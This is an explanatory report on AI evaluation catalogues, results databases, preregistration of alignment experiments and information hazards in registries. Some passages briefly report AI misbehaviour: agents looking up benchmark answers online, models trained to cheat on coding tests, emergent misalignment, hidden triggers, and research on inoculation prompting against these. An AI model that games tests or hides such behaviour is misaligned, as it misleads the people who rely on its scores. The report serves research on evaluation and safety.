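Submitting a test is now easier, but a listing is weaker evidence of the test's quality. Software checks that the file is complete, the code is public and the name is not already taken. For new tests, the AI model Claude also reads the code to check that it can run, matches its description and contains nothing malicious. These checks do not establish that the test measures what it is supposed to. The maintainers plan to add quality information to the entries and let users decide for themselves.

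This seems the right choice for a catalogue, because users can ignore a poor test that carries a warning, but they can't find a good one whose author gave up on submitting it. However, it also duplicates work, since every user now has to do some of the checking that the maintainers used to do once for everybody.

Claude also warns an author whose test has a similar name or title to an existing one, according to the Inspect Evals user guide. The author can acknowledge the warning and carry on. Like PROSPERO's similarity check, the warning comes late, because by then the author has written the test. The check could also miss an existing test of the same skill if its name is unrelated.

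The catalogue lets teams reuse a test instead of rebuilding it. An entry may also include scores from the author's own runs, but a team that wants to know how a new model performs will normally have to run the test itself.

### Every Eval Ever, a repository of results

A results repository can prevent some of the rerunning. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, describe a public database to which anyone can contribute. On May 4, 2026, it held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks, which had come in 31 different formats. It stores them all in one format, with five blocks of information:

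| Block | What it records | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who produced the result, and whether they developed the model | Developers may want a high score |
| Model | Which model it was, and which service or software ran it | The same model can give different answers on different services |
| Settings | Randomness, number of samples and other choices | Each of these can change the score |
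| Results | The score, its possible range, and whether higher or lower is better | A score of 0.31 may be good for toxicity and bad for coding |
| Individual answers (optional) | Each question, answer and score | Researchers can reanalyse the answers without running the model |

Few people would retype their old results into a new format, so the project supplies converters for logs from Inspect, HELM and lm-eval-harness, three widely used programs for running evaluations. Volunteers have written more converters for public leaderboards. Software then checks that each entry has the required fields. Many of the other fields are optional, so the database can include old, poorly documented results.

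That makes the database larger but harder to use. About 71% of the evaluation runs came through alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, and papers often omit details. For about 98% of runs, the database does not identify the service that ran the model.

Inconsistent model names also make runs harder to find. The list of the most frequently evaluated models has 610 runs under "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and 604 under "Claude 3.5 Sonnet". Someone who searched for one exact spelling would miss about half of them, much as vague drug names hid some entries in ClinicalTrials.gov.

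The database keeps conflicting results. Each run has its own identifier, and nobody can edit an entry once the project has accepted it. Under the project's proposed rules, a contributor corrects a mistake by adding a new entry, and the old one stays, marked as superseded. The maintainers can mark an entry as retracted or disputed, but they don't decide which of two properly conducted evaluations is correct. This is sensible because both scores may be right for the settings that produced them, though it leaves readers to work out which one applies.

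### When a stored score can replace a new run

A model's score can depend heavily on the software and settings used to test it. LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, when tested with HELM, and 48.8 with lm-eval-harness. A team whose own model scored 55 would have done worse than LLaMA 65B if it used HELM, but better if it used lm-eval-harness. The team can therefore skip testing LLaMA 65B only if the database has a score from the same software with matching settings.

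A stored score can also be wrong. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the scores for individual answers with the official records. On one benchmark, the official run and the new one used different questions because a data-processing tool had changed the order of the rows. On another, the official records for the model Pythia contained only empty answers, all with a score of zero. When the researchers ran Pythia, it gave real answers, a few of them correct. On a test of factual recall, about 92% of the scores matched. Repeating these runs was useful replication, since anyone relying on the official Pythia records would have mistaken a technical fault for a lack of ability.

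Evaluation Cards, the website that Reuel and colleagues built on this database, is meant to make such problems easier to spot. It adds descriptions of the benchmarks and warns readers when settings are missing or reported scores differ. In 181 cases, several organizations reported the same measure for the same model and benchmark, and in 94 of these (52%) their scores differed by more than the site's 5% threshold. For example, GPT-5's score on a set of mathematics problems ranged from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organizations.

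The site also gives a rough idea of how often evaluators repeat each other's published work. Of 49,865 pairings of a model with a benchmark, 98.2% had results from only one party. That suggests little duplication, but the count includes many obscure models that few people would want to test twice, and it leaves out unpublished runs. Repetition is much more common on popular tests. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, 166 of 401 models (41%) had scores from at least two organizations. Some of these organizations may have been checking a developer's claim or copying a score from elsewhere, so the overlap doesn't prove that anyone wasted effort.

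Researchers who want to ask new questions about old evaluation results usually need the models' individual answers. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduces OpenEval, a repository with more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 test questions. With these data, researchers can look for questions that are faulty or no longer separate strong models from weak ones, without paying to run any model. The paper argues that research groups currently duplicate effort because each has to collect and clean such data for itself. This duplication is easy to prevent because a second group only needs to know where to find the first group's data, not what the first group was planning.

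### The cost of rerunning evaluations

Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning the evaluations in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. They assume 230,000 evaluations of 1,000 questions each, with about 100 tokens (words or parts of words) per question and 20 per answer. In two of the three versions of their estimate, a second model judges the answers, which adds 60% to the number of tokens.

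| Version | Cost per evaluation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Very cheap model, no judge | $0.018 | $4,140 |
| Mid-priced model with a judge | $0.96 | $220,800 |
| Expensive model with a judge | $1.60 | $368,000 |

For the expensive model, each evaluation uses 160,000 tokens of input at $5 per million and 32,000 tokens of output at $25 per million:

0.16 × $5 + 0.032 × $25 = $1.60

The estimate is based on 20-token answers, so it is low for models that reason before they answer. At the same prices, a model that wrote 2,000 tokens per question would cost $50 per evaluation in output alone.

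But a stored result saves money only if someone would otherwise have produced it again. Nobody would want to rerun all 230,000 evaluations, so the cost of doing so doesn't measure what the database saves. If 50 researchers need the same score and can all use the stored one, the database saves 50 runs. Estimating the real saving would require data on who uses the results and what they would have done without them.

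Evaluations of agents are far more expensive, because an agent may take hundreds of steps on a single task. For their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks, which took 21,730 attempts at tasks and cost about $40,000. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the cost of 242 agent runs, after the leaderboard had grown, at about $46,000, or an average of $190 per run. That average is more than 100 times the highest figure in the table above. Some benchmarks cost much more. In *EarlyEval* (2026), running one agent once through a set of software problems cost over $2,200 with the most expensive model.

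So a stored agent result is potentially worth much more than a stored quiz score, but the published costs need checking. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) recalculated the cost of one of the leaderboard's 50-task runs as about $41.76, compared with the published $489.29. The difference came from how the accounting treated text that the model had already processed and could reuse at a discount.

Little of the $40,000 spent on the leaderboard seems to have duplicated earlier work, because many of its combinations of model and benchmark had no previously published results. The earlier results that did exist were hard to compare, since evaluators had tested at least four of the models with the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks. A registry could have shown Kapoor and colleagues which combinations others had tested, but they would still have had to rerun many of them to get comparable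 scores. Evaluators could avoid more of this cost by agreeing on a common setup before they start.

Kapoor and colleagues also published the complete logs, which can be more useful than the scores. They searched the logs and found agents that had looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task. They also found a scaffold that had leaked test data to the agent, but only after spending a significant amount running it. They threw out those results. Other teams can search the logs for other faults without paying for the runs again.

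### What government institutes share

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the UK, the US, Japan and the European Union. It began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. In 2026 it finished its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes this document as advice for independent evaluators.

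The guidance recommends starting with a survey of public benchmarks and considering whether others have already reported results on them. Evaluators should keep full logs, along with the model version, provider, code version and settings. These records contain most of what another team would need to reuse a result, but other teams can use them only if they are shared.

The guidance also calls preregistration best practice, describing it as reviewing and approving the planned experiments and a draft report before work on the model starts. An institute could do all of this internally, without other evaluators knowing about the plan.

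Canada's AI safety institute gives more detailed advice in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post in a series by network members. It says evaluators should publish at least the purpose of the evaluation, the method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and any conflict of interest. It also says they should withhold dangerous material, techniques for getting round a model's safeguards, and enough of the test questions to keep them out of training data. The post suggests giving trusted governments and the model's developer more detail than the public. This advice is about reporting an evaluation, so it would help a later team more than one working on the same question at the same time.

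The network has divided up work in advance, though. It published the results of its third joint testing exercise in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that, in the half on cybersecurity, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two models on two hacking benchmarks. They first ran the same baseline tests to check that their setups were consistent. Each then varied different settings, such as the number of attempts or the maximum number of tokens. Institutes from Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the transcripts.

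All three institutes needed to run the shared baseline. Otherwise, nobody could have told whether a different score came from the setting under study or from a fault in one institute's setup. After that, they did not all need to try every setting. For instance, doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. The other institutes could use that finding without repeating the test, although UK AISI warns that it may not hold for stronger models.

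The other half of the exercise tested, in nine languages, whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. Singapore led it, France and Kenya wrote new tasks, and the participants translated tasks and checked results in their own languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, describes an earlier exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Sharing this work made sense because few of the institutes could have covered all the languages alone.

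These exercises show that AI evaluators can divide their work without a registry when the group is small and willing. The third exercise had nine participants, which makes 36 pairs, so everyone could know what everyone else was doing. With 200 teams there would be 19,900 pairs, and a shared list would be much more useful. The third exercise also concentrated on methods, used public benchmarks and kept the names of the models secret, so it isn't evidence that institutes share the results of their most sensitive tests.

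### Coverage of dangerous capabilities

Most of the stored results come from ordinary benchmarks. The 25 most common benchmarks in Every Eval Ever account for about a quarter of its runs. They cover subjects such as science, mathematics, coding, finance and reading charts, and none mainly tests dangerous capabilities. The other runs are spread over more than 2,000 benchmarks. Some of these may test dangerous capabilities, but there doesn't seem to be a published count of how many do.

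The organizations that do most of the dangerous-capability testing are also largely missing from the database's list of contributors. None of the 27 listed sources is a government AI institute, METR, OpenAI or Anthropic, and Google DeepMind is listed with 108 of about 228,000 runs. Some of these organizations' results may have entered through research papers, but a searcher who finds no dangerous-capability score for a model can't conclude that nobody has tested it.

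Inspect Evals is probably more useful here, because the government institutes and METR use it for their own work. It has a section on safeguards, with tests such as whether an attacker can trick an agent into giving away data. But institutes and companies can keep their most sensitive tests private, and a public catalogue can't stop two of them from building the same private test.

The other tools have similar gaps. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard left cybersecurity for a later version. The network's guidance covers only tests that software can grade, and leaves out most tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, assessments by experts, and studies of how much a model helps people with a task. Those are some of the main ways to find out whether a model is dangerous, and some are expensive to repeat.

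### Evaluations that haven't finished

None of these tools lets a team see that another team has begun the same evaluation. Inspect Evals accepts an evaluation only once its code exists, and doesn't track who is running it. Every Eval Ever requires every entry to include results. Reuel and colleagues left plans out of Evaluation Cards because they wanted to include only information that evaluators are likely to publish with their results. They hope to link the cards to a preregistration system based on PREP-Eval once one exists.

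Researchers can post their plans on the Open Science Framework, but nobody seems to collect the plans for AI evaluations into one searchable list. Every Eval Ever already has fields for the evaluator, the model and the settings, so its maintainers could probably adapt the format to accept entries before there are results. They would then have to persuade evaluators to submit entries early enough for others to adjust their plans.

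## A registry for alignment projects

In the forum post *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, Aaron Scher considered building something like a trial registry for AI safety. Researchers would submit their plans before starting an experiment, and a linked journal would promise to publish the results whether or not the method worked, as with a registered report.

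Scher hoped that researchers would waste less time repeating work if they could see what others had already tried. He also thought automated researchers might one day forecast how AI systems will behave by reading many thousands of small studies, including failures, which is more than any human could read.

He had other objections. A failed project is almost no evidence against its method unless the team was competent, so someone would have to check the quality of the work, and the people able to do that may have better uses for their time. Some research would stay private, and researchers might not bother to write up failures for a journal their colleagues don't respect. Seeing each other's plans could also draw teams towards the same ideas, although it could equally stop them from all trying the same bad idea first.

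Scher concluded that the database didn't seem like a very good idea, given its costs and its chances of success. As cheaper steps, he suggested that respected researchers publicly encourage others to publish negative results and that funders offer small grants for writing them up. Nobody seems to have built the database since, but there is now some evidence on most of his points.

### Two teams with the same method

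In October 2025, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) published the same training method in separate papers, both called *Inoculation Prompting*.

If a model's training data contains programs that cheat by passing only the tests supplied with the problem, the model learns to cheat. With inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction asking for such a program to each training example, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. The model then cheats less, perhaps because it has learned to cheat only on request.

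Wichers and colleagues write in their acknowledgments that they discovered they were testing the same idea as Tan's team, and that Tan then suggested the name. Both papers also cite a third concurrent study, by Azarbal and colleagues, which applied the idea to reinforcement learning. But the first two teams' experiments overlapped less than their titles suggest:

| | Wichers and colleagues | Tan and colleagues |
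|---|---|---|
| Models | Small models that anyone can download | Mainly GPT-4.1 |
| Unwanted behaviour | Cheating on coding tests, sycophancy, toxic replies, reliance on a misleading cue | Broad misbehaviour after training on a narrow fault, hidden triggers, traits passed on through unrelated data |
| Place of the instruction | The user's message | The system prompt, which sets the model's general behaviour |
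| Which instructions work | Usually those that draw out the most bad behaviour before training | Those that describe the behaviour |

The two studies also found similar weaknesses. Tan's team could bring the unwanted behaviour back fairly easily with certain prompts. Wichers's team found that the method made two of the six models it tested more willing to misbehave when asked. Readers therefore have two largely independent sources of evidence on the method's strengths and limits, and would have had only one if one team had seen the other's registry entry and stopped.

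A registry might still have helped the teams find each other earlier and plan their experiments together. They made contact before publication without one, and the third study shared authors with the Wichers paper. Alignment researchers at a few well-connected organizations can often learn about each other's work this way, but a student elsewhere probably can't.

Something similar happened a year later with a refinement of the method. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the English instruction with a new word that the model learns as a label for the unwanted behaviour, and lists work by Ward and colleagues as concurrent. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which also uses a learned word, had come out two months earlier. In its experiments, prompts resembling those used in training could bring the misbehaviour back, often even when they negated the original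 instruction. A team starting on the same idea would have wanted to know this before designing its experiments.

### How much duplication there is

These cases show that duplication happens, but nobody seems to have counted how often it happens in alignment research. The nearest figure comes from *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), which looked for simultaneous discoveries at ICLR, a leading AI conference, from 2017 to 2025. Filtering reduced 483,809 pairs of papers to 162 candidates, and only four of those pairs were on the same topic. The paper concludes that simultaneous discoveries are about ten times rarer in AI than in physics.

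That is some evidence that duplicated effort is not a large problem, but it covers only one conference and AI in general rather than alignment. Much alignment research appears only as forum posts, which this method would miss.

Any count of duplicated projects based on publications will be too low, as is Clancy's estimate of simultaneous discoveries. If two teams work on the same question and each has an independent 50% chance of publishing, both will publish in only 25% of cases. For every pair that a reader could discover, there would be three others with one paper or none. These hidden pairs would probably include most of those in which the method failed, which are the cases where a later team most needs a warning.

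### Null results without a registry

Scher's worry that researchers wouldn't publish failures looks too pessimistic for at least one popular method, the sparse autoencoder. It splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features, in the hope that each will match a concept people can understand. The Shallow Review, a yearly survey of AI safety research, lists 44 papers on this approach and estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time researchers work on it.

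In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders had failed an important test. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised in ways the detector had not seen in training. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activity, did this almost perfectly. A classifier that used about 20 of the autoencoder's features could learn the training examples but did distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

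Smith and colleagues write that this result alone would not have changed their direction. They were also influenced by parallel projects that had found negative results on other tasks. One was *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both that paper and the DeepMind report, so some of the overlap was not accidental. The combined evidence persuaded a major team to change direction. A registry that had discouraged the later projects as duplicates could have delayed that decision.

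Prestigious venues also published these negative results. The paper by Kantamneni and colleagues appeared at ICML, another leading AI conference. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* appeared there a year later. It tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known features and found that three of four designs recovered only 7–9% of those features. But these papers questioned a method that dozens of people were using. Null results about little-known methods are much harder to publish, and there may be many more of them.

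Informal publication helps with some of them. Smith's team posted its findings online because it didn't consider them a good fit for a paper. OpenAI's *Hello World* introduces a blog for alignment work that the company otherwise wouldn't have published, including ideas too early or too narrow for a paper. This is close to Scher's first low-effort alternative, in which respected researchers set an example. But writers still choose which failures to share.

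### Judging whether a failure means anything

Scher was right that a failure tells readers little if the team was weak. Suppose a method has a 40% chance of being sound, and a skilled team can get a sound method to work 80% of the time. If a skilled team fails, the chance that the method is sound falls to:

(0.4 × 0.2) ÷ (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6) = 12%

If a method has a 40% chance of being sound, and a weak team can get a sound method to work only 20% of the time, the team's failure lowers that chance only to 35%. Someone who read only "tried it, didn't work" couldn't tell how much to lower their estimate.

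A useful report of a null result needs to include the exact prompts, and preferably the code, because even a good team can miss a working method over a small detail. When Wichers and colleagues used inoculation prompting to reduce sycophancy, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. A team that had tried only the second version might have registered inoculation prompting as a failure.

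Early successes can mislead too. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, by the Kantamneni team, describes promising results for sparse autoencoders that disappeared each time the team found a strong simpler method to compare them with.

Checking this kind of detail takes expert time, which Scher thought might be too valuable to spend on failures. The new Alignment Journal intends to pay for that time. Its post on policies, also titled *An Alignment Journal*, suggests spending about $3,000 per paper on reviewers, compared with the $50,000 to $200,000 it costs to produce a typical US research paper. One possible rate is $100 plus $20 per page, so an ordinary review of a five-page null result would cost $200. Finding an expert who wants to read it is probably a bigger obstacle than the money.

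The journal's organizers don't plan to make it the venue Scher had in mind, though. When a reader asked about accepting papers based on their experimental setup instead of their results, Jess Riedel, one of the journal's managing editors, called this a low priority. Riedel expects publication bias to be a smaller problem for the theoretical work intended for the journal than for psychology or economics. That may be right for proofs, but it leaves experiments such as those on sparse autoencoders without a guarantee of publication. The journal's announcement, *An Alignment Journal*, drew a similar question about replications of empirical work. The organizers don't yet plan to support replications.

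### Surveys and lists of projects

Researchers can already consult several lists to find out what others are doing. The Shallow Review divides the field into research agendas and, for many of them, gives a summary, the number of recent papers, estimated staff numbers, the funders and some of the people involved. This is roughly what Kitcher's scientists would need to spread themselves sensibly across methods.

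However, the staff estimates are very rough. The range for monitoring a model's written reasoning is 10 to 100 people, and many agendas have no estimate. The review also shows work that has already appeared. Its entry for inoculation prompting lists four papers and names from more than one of the teams, but nobody could have used it to discover the overlap while the teams were still running their experiments.

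Lists can draw researchers to one topic as well as spread them across many. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, to misbehave much more broadly. According to the Shallow Review, an agenda of open problems on this subject quickly led to a stream of work, and the survey counts 17 papers. This happened without a registry, and it could be the crowding that Scher feared or a successful division of labour, depending on how many of the papers addressed the same question.

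Such lists are difficult to keep up to date. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) complained that earlier catalogues left out relevant sources, went out of date and were hard for software to read. They found that the number of articles published each year on two of the main platforms had grown from fewer than 20 in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022.

AI has made this work easier. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers, built as a side project. The search began with about 350 papers and collected some 8,000 that cited at least three of them. Claude then read and tagged those it was confident were about AI safety. Because the search followed citations between papers, the database underrepresents blog posts and would tend to miss null results like DeepMind's, which appeared as a post.

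*AI Safety Ideas* introduced a website where people could suggest and prioritize research projects and find collaborators. Such a directory of ideas can help someone who needs a project, but listing an idea there doesn't show whether anyone is working on it.

### What a funder can see

Funders know about projects long before they appear on any of these lists. The UK's Alignment Project, a grant programme run by the AI Security Institute, received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries in its first round. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, staff assessed every application and invited 101 teams to submit full proposals. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60.

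The institute published a list of the 60 winning projects, so outsiders can avoid repeating those, but they can't see the other 740 or so proposals. Some of the rejected teams have probably found money elsewhere or gone ahead without it. Several may have proposed the same thing, in which case only the funder would know about the overlap.

The institute's announcement contains nothing about overlap between proposals, but measuring it would be fairly easy. Eight hundred applications make 319,600 pairs, which is too many for people to compare but manageable for software. The AI conference AAAI has already done this on a larger scale. *AAAI-26 Dual Submissions* (2026) describes how its organizers compared the titles and abstracts of 22,423 confidential submissions to find authors who had submitted the same work twice, and used a language model to judge how serious the overlap was. A funder would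 instead look for similar proposals with no authors in common. Staff could then read the few hundred most similar pairs and publish the number of real duplicates without naming anyone.

This would be the first good evidence on how often alignment researchers plan the same project. It would leave out company research and anyone who didn't apply. Also, a funder that asks for work on particular problems will naturally receive similar proposals.

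A funder could also ask applicants for permission to introduce them to others with similar plans. The Alignment Project's grants can be as large as £1 million, according to Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025), so preventing one large duplicate could pay for many introductions. But it has no registry like PROSPERO to search for work outside its own files.

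### Why alignment projects are harder to register than trials

Many alignment projects begin with exploration, so they lack the fixed question and clear starting point of a drug trial, which starts when the first patient enrols. Tan and colleagues, for example, found their first evidence on traits passed through unrelated data while investigating inoculation more generally. Kantamneni's team hoped to show that sparse autoencoders were useful and ended up writing a paper on their shortcomings.

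If these teams had registered on their first day, their entries would soon have been wrong, but if they had waited until the question was settled, they might already have done much of the work. A registry could let researchers change their entries, as PROSPERO does, but researchers busy following a surprising result have little reason to update them.

Paperwork also takes up a larger share of a short project. An hour spent on a form is trivial for a two-year trial, but it is more than 1% of a two-week project of 80 working hours, and that project may be over before anyone else reads the entry. Registration makes more sense for the year-long projects, where a team has time to react to what it finds in the registry.

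Nobody is in a position to make alignment researchers register their projects, because they can download a model and start work without asking anyone. Medical researchers, by contrast, need approval from an ethics committee, and perhaps a regulator, before treating patients, and those bodies can insist on registration.

Medical journals were able to make researchers register trials only because the leading journals acted together. Riedel points out that if only one alignment journal required preregistration, researchers could publish elsewhere. Riedel also thinks a requirement would be too cumbersome for exploratory science, and workable only for something like a late-stage medical trial or a decisive experiment on a contentious question. The Alignment Journal is also not yet in a position to impose requirements. According to *The Alignment Journal*, it was still inviting selected papers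 in 2026 and planned to open submissions to everyone in October.

Funders have more power because they could make registration a condition of a grant. The Alignment Project could start with its 60 winners, whose plans experts have already reviewed. But this requirement wouldn't cover the large teams inside AI companies or the many people who work without a grant.

### AI systems that do research

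Scher mentioned automated researchers as one possible group of readers. They have since become a much stronger reason to record failures. Chauhan (2026) argues in *Dead Science Walking* that AI systems that learn from published research will inherit its publication bias and spread the resulting errors faster than people can correct them.

Chauhan measures the problem with a "null result gap", the share of published claims presented as successes minus the share that are actually true or hold up when others repeat the work. In psychology, about 92% of published hypotheses appear as successes, but only 36% of studies in a well-known project replicated:

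0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56

The paper's rough estimates for drug discovery and cancer biology are 0.60 and 0.35. It has none for AI research.

Chauhan then estimates how much an AI system might add to the bias. The system may find positive studies more easily than negative ones, summarize them too confidently, and favor exciting claims when evaluating the results. Chauhan assigns these three stages multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, for a combined multiplier of 2.18.

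Chauhan describes this number as an index, and it shouldn't be taken as a measurement. It is the product of multipliers that Chauhan chose by rounding figures from studies of related problems, not by testing an AI researcher. The gap itself can't grow by that factor. If 36% of psychology's claims are true, the gap can't exceed 0.64 even if every claim appears as a success, which is only 1.14 times the original 0.56. It is still plausible that the biases push in the same direction.

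The paper describes several ways this could go wrong. One is "confident rediscovery", in which a system proposes an idea that has already failed. Another is "replication laundering", in which one AI system makes a claim, a second cites it, and the claim then reappears as if someone had confirmed it independently. A registry could help prevent the first by recording failures, and the second by giving studies permanent numbers, which would let readers check whether two papers rest on the same experiment.

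There is some evidence that AI systems don't simply repeat the published literature. *IdeaTaste* compared proposals from the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash with 1,136 human papers from 2026 on automated research. The human papers restated earlier approaches and research plans many times more often than the AI proposals did. The AI proposals may still not have been new, because several teams may have tried the same ideas and never reported that they failed. Without a record of failures, neither a human nor an AI reader can tell whether an idea missing from the literature is new or has already failed.

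Chauhan proposes a database that records each null result's hypothesis, protocol, outcome, effect size and uncertainty, and source, with a link to any preregistration. The database alone wouldn't be enough, because a search for a hypothesis tends to bring up studies that support it. An AI researcher would need instructions to search specifically for failures.

Automated research also weakens two of Scher's objections. An agent can save its code and logs as it works and write up a failure in minutes, so publishing null results takes much less effort than it would for a person. Another agent can rerun the experiment to see whether the first made a mistake, which reduces the need for expert reviewers. This works best for small experiments like the 30-minute training runs in Chen and colleagues' study.

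The same low costs could fill a registry with trivial failures. They also reduce the value of each entry, since it may be cheaper for an agent to rerun a small experiment than to check whether an old one was sound. Records of failures would save the most on long training runs and other work that remains expensive to repeat.

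## Dangerous information in a registry

Most of the information in a registry would be harmless, but some could help a person make a weapon or break into a computer network. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". People often shorten the term to infohazard and use it for the information itself.

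A registry of AI safety research could do harm in four ways. An entry could describe a dangerous method. A result could show which model is best at helping with a harmful task. A missing or withdrawn entry could reveal that someone found something worth hiding. Test questions published in the registry could end up in the training data of later models and spoil the test.

### Methods and results

In Bostrom's terms, a data hazard comes from specific details, such as a weapon's blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, when a capable person could work out the details alone. An attention hazard comes from pointing out the most dangerous of many known possibilities, which saves an attacker from having to search for it.

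A full evaluation plan could reveal dangerous details, such as the laboratory steps that novices find hardest or the prompts that get round a model's safeguards. A one-line entry omits these details but can still draw attention to a harm. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes how Japan took Western powers' public renunciation of biological weapons in the Geneva protocols as a sign that the weapons were useful, and began developing its own. If 30 teams registered tests for the same narrow harm, an attacker might likewise conclude that experts considered it the most promising. Listing projects under broad categories such as "virology" would reveal less.

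A result that names the model helps an attacker more directly, because the attacker doesn't have to try one model after another. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an association of AI developers, recommends generally naming the models, except when the results would significantly increase biological risks. It is inconsistent about models that are already public. One passage recommends naming them so that outside experts can help fix the problem, while another recommends withholding the name of any model with a serious exploitable weakness.

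If the decision about which fields to publish is made after the result is known, readers can learn from what is missing. Suppose evaluators run 100 tests and find a dangerous capability in 10. If they name the model in the 90 clean reports and leave it out of the other 10, readers can tell which tests found something, and may be able to guess the models from the dates and the testers. A registry could avoid this by deciding which fields are public before the tests begin. But it would then have to treat clean and dangerous results alike, so other evaluators might lose access to 90 results that it could safely have published.

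### Missing and withdrawn entries

Aaron Scher raised a related problem in *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*. If researchers leave dangerous projects out of a registry, a novice could identify those projects by looking for the gaps. The gaps are harder to see today because nobody has a clear map of the field. Scher's own reply was that the argument "proves too much", since it would count against any clear map. Surveys such as the Shallow Review would be dangerous by the same reasoning.

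The reply is convincing for topics that nobody has registered, because most of them will be missing for ordinary reasons. It is less convincing when a team registers a study and never reports it. Scher himself warns that this silence may reveal too much. Bostrom says of secrecy in general that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable.

A missing result reveals less when many studies lack results. Suppose teams abandon 60 registered studies for ordinary reasons, such as lack of money, and withhold the results of 2 others because they are dangerous. A reader who finds a study without results can infer only a 3% chance that it found something dangerous (2 ÷ 62). If registry staff then ask the teams for explanations and get them for 55 of the 60 abandoned studies, only seven unexplained studies remain, and the chance rises to 29% (2 ÷ 7).

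A registry that gets better at exposing unreported studies also reveals more about the dangerous ones. To limit this, it could give every abandoned study the same public label and have an independent person privately check why each was abandoned. Readers would then have to trust that person not to help teams hide embarrassing results.

### Test questions in training data

AI developers train models on text from the internet, so a published test may end up in the training data. A model can then reproduce a memorized answer instead of working it out. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes a simple check in which researchers give a model the first words of a test question and see whether it completes the question word for word.

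The problem is getting worse. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some base models, which have not yet been trained to be assistants, could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in the prompt. Researchers who start from a public base model therefore can't assume that their test was absent from its training data.

In a test for dangerous capabilities, leaked answers would tend to cause false alarms. Suppose a model can work out 40% of the answers and has also memorized a random 35% of them. It will score:

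0.35 + 0.65 × 0.4 = 61%

A developer who treats any score below 60% as safe would wrongly conclude that the model might be dangerous. On an honesty test, the developer could instead be wrongly reassured, because a model that has seen the questions may have learned the approved answers without becoming more honest.

Some authors add a canary string to their tests. This is a unique sequence of characters that developers can search for to keep the tests out of their training data. It works only if developers look for it.

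A registry can mostly avoid publishing dangerous information, because an entry needs the test's name but not its questions. Deciding what to publish is harder for a catalogue, which exists to share tests. Jay, head of technology and standards at Inspect Evals, suggests that authors first ask whether they would mind AI companies training on the test. They might welcome it for a test of moral reasoning, but presumably not for one on dangerous biology.

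### When the least cautious person decides

Even well-meaning researchers are likely to publish something dangerous if enough of them have the chance. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who can each take some action alone, such as publishing a discovery. All of them want what is best for everyone, but some overestimate the benefits, and it takes only one of them to act. If each person has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful action to be worthwhile, the chance that at least one of N people does so is:

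1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

In one of their examples, each person has about a 16% chance of mistakenly publishing something harmful. The chance that at least one person publishes it is then about 50% with four people and 97% with 20. These figures assume that people's errors are independent. Researchers who rely on the same evidence will make some of the same mistakes, so the chance would rise more slowly as more people are added.

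If one registry rejects an entry as too dangerous, the team could submit it to another. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* (Smith and Sandbrink, 2022) reports that at least one paper was turned away by a preprint server over public health concerns and later posted by another. It suggests that when one server flags a paper, the others should wait until reviewers have assessed it. AI registries would need a similar agreement.

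If any one person can block an action, the most cautious person decides. Suppose five reviewers each independently have a 16% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless entry. If a single objection is enough to block it, they will block about 58% of harmless entries. A majority vote would reduce this to about 3%. Bostrom and colleagues recommend voting, sharing evidence, and requiring a stronger case for acting when more people could act.

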